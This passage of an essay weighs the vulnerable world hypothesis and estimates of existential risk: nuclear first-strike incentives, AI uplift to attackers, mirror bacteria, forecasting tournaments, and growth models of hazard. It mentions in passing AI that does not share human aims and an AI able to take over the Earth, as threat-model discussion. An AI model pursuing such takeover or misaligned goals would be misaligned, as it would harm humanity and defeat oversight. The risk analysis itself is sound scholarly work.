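Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because their materials are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no private group ever has. But more than nine people could start a nuclear war. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, who says that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several levels down the chain of command. In August 1991, the leaders of the attempted coup in Moscow held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

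The more serious nuclear danger is an incentive to strike first. In a note, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the United States knew exactly where Soviet missile submarines were. If he was right, the world was for a while closer to the imagined case than strategists believed. Better sensors, drones and data analysis may weaken retaliatory forces again, especially small ones, and so could make existing arsenals more dangerous even if they don't grow.

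Engineered pandemics come closer to making mass destruction easy, because a pathogen reproduces by itself. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get biological and nuclear weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. The need for practical skill seems to have protected the public better than any shortage of people with bad intentions, so it matters a great deal whether technology is removing that need.

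### What AI changes

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in virology comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modeled such work, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the main sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the individual tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

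The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, since only four or five people in each group finished. It did not test trained biologists or organized teams, and developers have since released much stronger models. If assistance made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole procedure would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial did not find such an effect, but too few people finished to rule one out.

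Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Both companies were assessing their own products against thresholds they wrote themselves. Their assessments suggest that AI already strengthens skilled attackers, but do not show that a large number of people can now devastate civilization. A cyberattack would probably reach Bostrom's threshold only if it disabled power, food supply or military systems across much of the world for a long time.

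AI can also be dangerous without helping anyone attack. In a note, Bostrom describes a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The incentives resemble those of a first strike, although nobody intends harm. An advanced system might also have a flaw that every developer has missed. AI therefore belongs in several of his categories. It can also change how many people are able to use other dangerous technologies.

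### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has built one yet, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

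Early supporters of mirror life expected it to be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* notes that George Church and Ed Regis's book *Regenesis* presented it as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who warned against creating it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the group were skeptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make such an organism themselves.

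The danger of mirror bacteria comes from the same mirror-image molecules that made them seem safe. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares a protein for immune recognition, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying, in animals and plants as well as people. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

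Food is the most obvious obstacle for mirror bacteria, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, reply that common bacteria can also live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that a slow-growing population still expands if very little kills it. They liken the effect on patients to that of two inherited disorders, each of which disables one part of the immune system and kills 40 percent or more of those affected, even with aggressive treatment. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. The working parts of the immune system might compensate if they operate alongside the impaired ones, but if each part depends on the one before, a single failure could stop the whole response. Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so their paper is not an independent check on the warning.

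Other scientists have found weak points in the argument. Slides from the National Academies describe microbial predators that probably do not depend on handedness to catch their prey, including some that filter whatever is in the water. The slides also suggest that antibodies some people already have might provide an early defense. In the American Association of Immunologists newsletter (AAI, 2025), a Dr. Perrin objected that the warning included too little about how the immune system can respond and about the many drugs already available. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* adds that discussion so far has concentrated on the dangers, and it aims to cover the opportunities as well.

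The objection about drugs is only partly convincing. Cooper and Sweere agree that some existing antibiotics should work, but antibiotics usually need help from the immune system, and nobody could treat every forest and lake. The evidence on predators matters more, because the worst outcome requires a population that nothing in nature controls. The slides do not show that predators would eat enough mirror bacteria to do this. There is no mirror bacterium to study, so both sides reason from separate molecules and from comparisons. A peer reviewer of *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* complained that several passages relied on hypothetical scenarios instead of robust experiments, and much of the field has the same problem.

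Estimates of when someone could build a mirror bacterium are vague. The 2024 warning put it at least a decade away, and two of its signatories estimate 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Before the warning, well-meaning scientists might have made mirror life believing it was harmless, which made it a good example of a hidden danger. That is less likely now, but Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarizes a RAND report, says that people who reject the warning, trust their own containment or want a weapon might still try. According to Adamala and colleagues, once a contained version exists, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. From then on, the danger would also depend on how many people knew how to remove them.

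### Does knowledge also provide the defense?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge. He thinks a civilization fails because it has not learned enough soon enough. Some who share his outlook argue that useful inventions greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so every black ball in the urn should have at least one white ball that neutralizes it. For example, better vaccines and protective equipment might defeat an engineered disease.

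Bostrom can agree with much of this, since he accepts that vulnerabilities can close. But even a large number of useful inventions may not include one that counters a particular weapon. He thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear explosions, and that in some areas attackers may keep the advantage however far technology advances. A defense must also be in place wherever an attack might come. Mirror antibiotics and engineered predators might protect a hospital or a field, but Adamala and colleagues do not believe that anyone could deploy them across the world's ecosystems fast enough. Even if Deutsch is right that a solution always exists in principle, people may not find it, pay for it and distribute it before they need it.

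### Are inventions random draws?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a lottery, when engineers build each technology out of earlier ones in steps they can explain. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about controlling research to the despair of a driver whose car has thousands of parts, when a good mechanic knows how they fit together. He thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He also notes that luck is very hard to prove, so our survival so far does not show that we were lucky.

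Mirror life is evidence for his view, because scientists identified the danger at least a decade before anyone could create it. Bostrom also concedes that the simple urn is unrealistic, and suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their color. But maps can be badly wrong. In 1933, Szilard thought of the chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The wrong people might also use a good map. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, worries that naming a dangerous technology can almost be enough to bring it about, and believes that early warnings about AI inspired several ambitious people to found what are now the leading AI companies.

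Even if inventions were independent draws, a safe record would give little assurance about future ones. After 1,000 major inventions without a black ball, we could be fairly confident that the chance per invention is below 0.3 percent. But at 0.3 percent, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one black ball. In reality, the chance per invention changes over time, because newer technologies are more powerful than older ones but defenses also accumulate.

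Ćirković's other objection is that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much as a fixed quantity. He argues that totalitarian rule produces people who despise humanity, an effect he names after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so heavy surveillance might increase the number of people it is supposed to catch. A novel is poor evidence for the size of this effect, but the effect could matter. If repression made each of 10,000 people able to destroy civilization three times as likely to do so, the risk over a century would rise from 63 to 95 percent.

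The typology may also have a gap. In *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that growing complexity can make a civilization fragile, so that a combination of failures might cause it to collapse. No single invention would then be the black ball, and looking for dangerous inventions one by one would miss the problem.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and nobody can explore more than a tiny part of them. Even a cheap invention that killed everyone would not prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Bostrom's wording also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. If centuries pass safely, a supporter can say that the black ball is still to come, or that governments had already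 moved far enough from the default condition.

Nielsen proposes a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which we are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make extinction nearly inevitable, even under the default condition. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses. He complains that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. This seems fair, because the friendly hypothesis is just as hard to test, and a critic who rejects Bostrom's claim as speculation cannot treat its opposite as established.

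Intuition doesn't help much in choosing between them. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen imagines a planet whose air normally smothers fire but whose sand, once lit, would burn and spread the flames everywhere. Its inhabitants, with no experience of fire, would consider the danger absurd until they understood enough chemistry, and by then any of them could start the blaze. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly.

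He also argues that whether such dangers exist depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics and the current level of technology, which he used to think settled the matter. Fire is less of a threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, building codes and a fire service, and whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one century and a gray one in another.

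Researchers can still test narrower questions, such as whether microbial predators consume mirror molecules, whether AI helps a trained biologist as well as a beginner, and how easily new sensors find submarines. The results can change how probable a reasonable person considers each danger, but they cannot settle which possible technologies would destroy civilization.

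## Estimating the risk over several centuries

The evidence about existential risk is much better for natural dangers than for human-made ones. Fossils show how long humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and disease, whereas most of the technologies that might destroy it are less than a century old or do not exist yet.

### The natural baseline

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the genus *Homo* for about 2 million. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used these survival times to set an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. If that risk were a constant 1 in 14,000 per year, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 870,000 per year (about 1 in 8,700 per century), the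 genus would have had about a one-in-ten chance of lasting 2 million years, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

The obvious objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived long enough to date fossils can do this calculation, so its long record might reflect extreme luck rather than low risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would therefore find a short record. When they model the arrival of science as a chance event, their limits change by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe. The limits also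 fit the fossil record of related human species, which typically lasted several hundred thousand years.

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) repeat a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that natural shocks may now interact with fragile modern systems in ways early humans never faced. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

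We have no comparable record for human-made dangers, but a rough calculation suggests that they are larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk, and more than 250 times the limit of 1 in 870,000.

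In the 500-year example above, a halted world had to last 1,750 years to match the value of progress. If it faced only natural dangers, at 1 in 870,000 a year, it would have a 99.8 percent chance of lasting that long. But a halt today would not bring the risk back down to the natural rate, because nuclear arsenals and modern biology would remain.

### Estimating dangers without a precedent

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded the methods behind them. The most abstract method is the doomsday argument, which uses only our place in history. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of all humans who will ever live, there is a 95 percent chance that we are not among the first 5 percent, and therefore that the total will be less than 20 times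 the number born so far. Different versions of the argument have produced a risk below 2.5 percent over the next 5,100 years and a risk of 20 percent in the next century alone. Beard and colleagues rate the argument very low for rigor and usefulness, though they think it may help someone choose a first guess before looking at evidence.

Another method is to extrapolate from smaller events. Researchers have assumed, for instance, that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a fixed factor. They then use records of small attacks to estimate the probability of one that kills billions. The estimate depends on the same pattern holding for attacks far deadlier than any on record.

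Researchers can also estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. For research on more dangerous flu viruses to cause a pandemic, a laboratory worker must become infected and the infection must spread outside the laboratory. Two teams applied the same simple model to this risk, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because they disagreed about the inputs.

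*Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) concluded that none of the high estimates of extinction risk at the time was based on a rigorous method. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. This can expose mistakes and stop the loudest person from dominating, but it cannot supply missing evidence. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's reply to Beard and colleagues, points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past events.

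### Ord's one in six

Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is still the best known. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He assigns 1 in 10 to AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 to all natural dangers together. He also assigns 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 to other human-made ones, so nearly a third of the total comes from causes he does not examine individually.

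These are Ord's personal judgments, and he offers them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that readers may anchor on them too strongly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to assume that the estimates involve some guesswork. They report that critics find his figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high, and that another team judged extinction from an engineered pathogen alone extremely unlikely. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes his figures for pandemics and AI. It argues that accurate numbers matter because Ord's main thesis is that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk.

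Ord's estimate of one in six may be too low for a future of unrestrained progress, even by his own reasoning. He writes in *The Precipice* that his figures already allow for humanity recognizing these dangers and acting, and that they would be substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. His estimate therefore includes some restraint, and a world that could not refuse a dangerous invention would have fewer ways to act.

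Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk in February 2024, but gave no new numbers because none had changed enough. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered, which reduced the danger itself. The likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had also narrowed, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which meant the danger had always been smaller than it seemed. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction.

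He found the changes in both pandemic risk and AI risk mixed. Several teams developed Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and governments had begun to take the danger from AI seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

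### Experts and forecasters

One person's estimate may reflect their temperament, so it helps to ask many people and have them argue. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to do this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk, and 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events months or a few years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams with their own group, and finally in mixed teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

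The table compares their median estimates with Ord's. The comparison is approximate because the tournament estimates are for extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, while Ord's cover a full hundred years and include a permanent collapse.

| Cause | Ord | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
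| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer. Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues (2024) tried again in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group ended with a median of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group with 0.12 percent. When the question covered the next thousand years and also included drastic falls in population or wellbeing, the medians were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptical group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do severe harm, which matters less for an estimate over several centuries.

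There are reasons to distrust both groups. People who already fear a danger are more likely to become experts on it. Superforecasters learned their skill on questions that resolve quickly, and nobody knows how well it carries over to events decades away. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a check of the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. It reached that level in July 2025. This counts somewhat against the lowest estimates of AI risk, which partly depended on AI progressing slowly. But participants who had been more accurate so far did not give systematically higher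 or lower estimates of extinction, so we cannot use the results to decide which group to believe.

Other surveys also give high estimates. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19 percent for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad. Agreement among such surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents have often read the same arguments, and many have read each other's estimates.

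### From one century to several

A risk of one in six per century is equivalent to about 0.18 percent a year. If it stayed constant, humanity would have a 58 percent chance of surviving three centuries and a 40 percent chance of surviving five. If the yearly rates implied by the tournament's medians also stayed constant, the chance of surviving three centuries would be 79 percent based on the experts' forecasts and 96 percent based on the superforecasters'. Together, these estimates put the chance that humanity does not survive the next 300 years between about 4 and 42 percent.

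None of these people forecast a constant rate, however, and uncertainty about the rate changes the answer. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or about 32 percent a century. The average for this century is again one in six, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is 46 percent, against 16 percent with a constant one in six. Nearly all of that 46 percent comes from the case where the risk is 1 percent. Multiplying out an average estimate therefore gives too gloomy a long-run forecast when the average combines very different possible rates.

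In the same example, people who had survived three centuries would have good reason to think they lived in the safer world. Their estimate of the risk for the next century would have dropped from 17 to about 9 percent, though the danger itself had not changed. A fall in *estimated* risk is therefore easy to predict, but it does not show that the danger will fall, and the value of reducing the danger now depends heavily on whether it will.

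### What a safer century is worth

It seems natural that the more danger humanity is in, the more valuable it is to reduce that danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is often false, first in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and then in a revised version, *High risk, low reward*. He uses a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

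v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is one in six, this comes to 5v, so the whole future is worth only as much as five centuries like this one. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or fv. With r at one in six and f at 0.1, the chance of survival rises from 83.3 to 85 percent, surviving is worth 6v, and the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century. The gain does not depend on r, because a higher risk gives people more to reduce but also shortens the future that they save, and these two effects cancel exactly.

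This weakens Bostrom's argument that safety should come before speed. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, but he assumed a future lasting billions of years. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the same reduction is worth 0.06v, or a delay of about six years.

Thorstad tests whether other assumptions restore the importance of reducing risk. With r at one in six, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 0.6v if each century is better than the last by a constant amount, 6.6v if value grows with the square of time, and about 109v if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilization spreading through space in all directions. Exponential growth of 20 percent or more per century would make the future infinitely valuable in this model. Thorstad considers such growth implausible over the long run, because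 a vastly larger economy need not mean vastly better or more numerous lives. In the other cases, the same proportional cut is still worth more when the risk is lower.

The variant of the model in which risk falls in every century is more relevant to the choice between unrestrained and restrained progress, since a lasting ability to refuse dangerous inventions would have that effect. A 10 percent cut in every century's risk is worth only 0.67v, while a 90 percent cut, from one in six to one in sixty, is worth 54v. Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could affect risks in the distant future, which is reasonable for a single project or institution. But supporters of restraint hope for a large and lasting reduction, which would be worth a great deal under the model if they could achieve it.

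The remaining possibility is the time of perils. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently, and let S be the value of the future once it has fallen. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The first part is what humanity gains during the dangerous period, which is always less than fv. The second part comes from the greater chance of reaching safety. If only this century is dangerous and the risk afterwards is 0.1 percent a century, S is 999v and a 10 percent cut is worth about 17v, compared with 0.1v if the danger never ends. The table gives the value of the same cut under other assumptions, with r at one in six during the dangerous period.

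| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.7v | 17v | 167v |
| 2 centuries | 1.4v | 14v | 139v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.1v | 80v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 3.3v | 32v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Surviving a period of high risk therefore has great value only if the risk falls a long way, and fairly soon. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to improve the odds. The second would do better to enjoy the time left, because they will almost certainly die whatever they do.

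The fall in risk also has to happen in the same scenario as the high risk today. In the earlier example, where the risk was either 1 or 32 percent a century and we did not know which, the future is worth about 50v on average, ten times as much as with a constant risk of one in six. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.1v, because most of the future's value lies in the 1 percent scenario, where there is little risk to cut.

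### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad thinks that people who consider the present very dangerous have a particular problem here. They attribute the high risk to the power of today's technology, but future technology will be more powerful still. By that reasoning alone, the danger should grow, so they need a further reason to expect it to fall.

Settling space is one way the risk might fall, since a disaster on one planet would spare the others. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the idea of a time of perils, believed that every civilization that survives must become spacefaring. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but on Ord's figures natural dangers are a tiny part of the total risk. People could carry an engineered pathogen to Mars, and a few colonists could hardly stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Ćirković replies that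 settlements light-years apart would have years to prepare for a threat that can't travel faster than light. Thorstad agrees, but expects it to take many millennia to settle places that far apart. Faster scientific progress might shorten the wait, but a ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would still need more than 40 years to reach the nearest star.

Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and thinks it may acquire patience, prudence and unity. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect standards of reasoning to rise this century. Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to support a hundredfold or greater fall in risk. He estimates that uniting the world could make survival at most twenty times as important to whoever decides, because a country with 5 percent of the world's people already has reason to care about 5 percent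 of the victims. Patience has limits too, because voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity leaves out its main benefit. Countries keep nuclear arsenals and race to build dangerous technologies mostly because they fear one another. If unity ended that fear, it would remove some of the dangers themselves, even if people cared no more about survival than before. Whether the world will unite is harder to judge. In his 2024 talk, Ord pointed to the attention that the United Nations and national governments now give existential risk, but he observed that countries cooperated against Covid for only a few months before their old divisions returned.

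Another reason to expect a fall is that the risk from AI may be mainly a transition risk, which would not return every century. Removing the 1 in 10 for AI from Ord's total still leaves a risk of about 7 percent a century. If that risk continued forever, cutting this century's danger by a tenth would be worth only about 0.2v. For the risk to fall to 0.1 percent a century, AI would also have to protect humanity from the other dangers, perhaps by detecting new pathogens immediately or making treaties easy to verify.

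Some writers do expect this, including Bostrom, who has suggested that advanced AI might put civilization under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. *High risk, low reward* mentions this argument in a note but does not assess it, because the argument raises too many separate questions about AI. This is a serious gap, because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate. Economists also argue that richer societies will choose to buy more safety.

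Thorstad concluded in 2022 that the time of perils hypothesis was probably false, but the later version of the paper concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The weaker conclusion seems right. It still allows some chance that the hypothesis is true, and even a small chance can make reducing risk much more valuable. A person who gives a 10 percent chance to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, and otherwise expects the danger to continue, should value a 10 percent cut in this century's risk at about 1.8v, eighteen times its value if the danger is certain to continue. However, the smaller the probability and the larger the value at stake, the more this argument depends on a number that nobody can check.

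The hypothesis is also harder to reconcile with unrestrained progress than with progress in general. Wisdom and unity would lower the risk largely by leading people to delay or refuse dangerous inventions, which they cannot do in an unrestrained world. Sagan wrote that the civilizations that survive "place limits on what may and what must not be done". Without such limits, the risk could fall only through defenses that keep ahead of every new weapon, distance between settlements, or an AI that imposes restraint itself.

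## Testing whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing all technology together is usually a mistake, even if new technology is what endangers civilization and faster progress would make the next few decades more dangerous. They start from very few assumptions and then add more, and people dispute the later ones.

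### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Any level combines dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, with protections, such as fast vaccines, and δ(A) is the yearly hazard that results. Cumulative risk is this hazard added up over all future years:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt.

Technology passes through each level only once, so we can add up the same risk level by level instead of year by year. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, in units of A per year, it spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit. Therefore

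X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Speed now appears only as a divisor, so faster progress lowers X. Suppose the next stretch of technology would take 100 years to develop at the present pace, and the hazard is 0.2 percent a year at either speed considered here. At the present pace, the stretch adds 0.2 to X, and the chance of surviving it is 82 percent. At double speed, it takes 50 years and adds 0.1, and the chance rises to 90 percent.

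People living through such a speed-up might well think it was making things worse. If the hazard is rising with technology, faster progress makes it rise sooner, so the next decade is more dangerous than it would have been. But the world also leaves the dangerous levels earlier. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. The result also requires the acceleration to last. A boom that lifts technology above its normal path for a while and then fades can raise the total risk, because the world spends extra time at a more dangerous level without getting through it any sooner.

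A permanent halt is the worst case in this model because the hazard rate never falls, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be lower than it is today, but people would have to repeat the past century's industrialization and nuclear standoffs. If the world were set back this way enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

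Acceleration does not always help. If the hazard never falls toward zero, or falls too slowly, X is infinite and a temporary acceleration only brings the catastrophe forward. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make long-run survival possible. Suppose the hazard is 1/A. If A grows as 1 + t, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t), which is too slow, and the chance of long-run survival is zero. If a permanent acceleration makes A grow as (1 + t)² instead, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent.

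So far, the argument gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, and Thorstad doubts that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that someone persuaded by this model alone would be accelerating progress "on the blind hope" that the trend reverses.

### Why richer people might buy safety

Their reason for expecting a fall is economic. As before, consumption is C = A·x, where x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after banning risky processes and paying for safety. The hazard rate is now

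δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous better technology is if policy stays the same, and β measures how much safety people get by giving up consumption. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that does both consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard.

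This only works if β is greater than α. Otherwise nobody can lower the hazard while keeping consumption constant, and people could survive only by gradually cutting consumption to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilization. They also set β above 1, so that each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before.

A planner then chooses x at every moment, weighing consumption now against the discounted value of the future. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner eventually begins to reduce x, and from then on the hazard falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found one in pollution. If existential risk follows the same curve, ordinary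 preferences could produce a time of perils, and the argument for one would not depend on predicting which inventions are coming.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility. When the planner has chosen x well, the gain from consuming slightly more must equal the harm from the extra risk:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the value of civilization's future. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does v. As C grows, the left side shrinks toward zero, so the hazard must shrink with it. Consumption grows exponentially in the model, so the hazard falls exponentially and X is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the left side stays constant while v grows in proportion to time. The hazard then falls as 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1.

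Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with much macroeconomic research. This value is reasonable for people at today's incomes, but nobody has observed people a hundred times richer, and new goods could keep consumption valuable for longer than the formula implies. Anyone who relies on a high γ to argue that growth makes us safer must also accept that safety is most of the benefit of growth for people who are already rich.

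### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows 2 percent a year, the planner discounts the future at 2 percent, α is 1 and β is 2. The simulated hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises to about 0.16 percent over roughly the next 25 years, and then falls. From today onward, the simulated civilization has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

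The sacrifices eventually become enormous. In the long run x, the share of possible consumption that people keep, falls 1.2 percent a year, halving about every 58 years. People still grow richer because technology improves faster than x falls, but their consumption rises 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

To measure the effect of speed, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead. The world skips the hazard it would have faced in those ten years, which reduces X by 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain cannot be much larger, because the leap removes only ten years of exposure. The remaining X is about 0.42, so if rushing through the decade raised later hazards by just 3 percent, the leap would lower the chance of survival overall.

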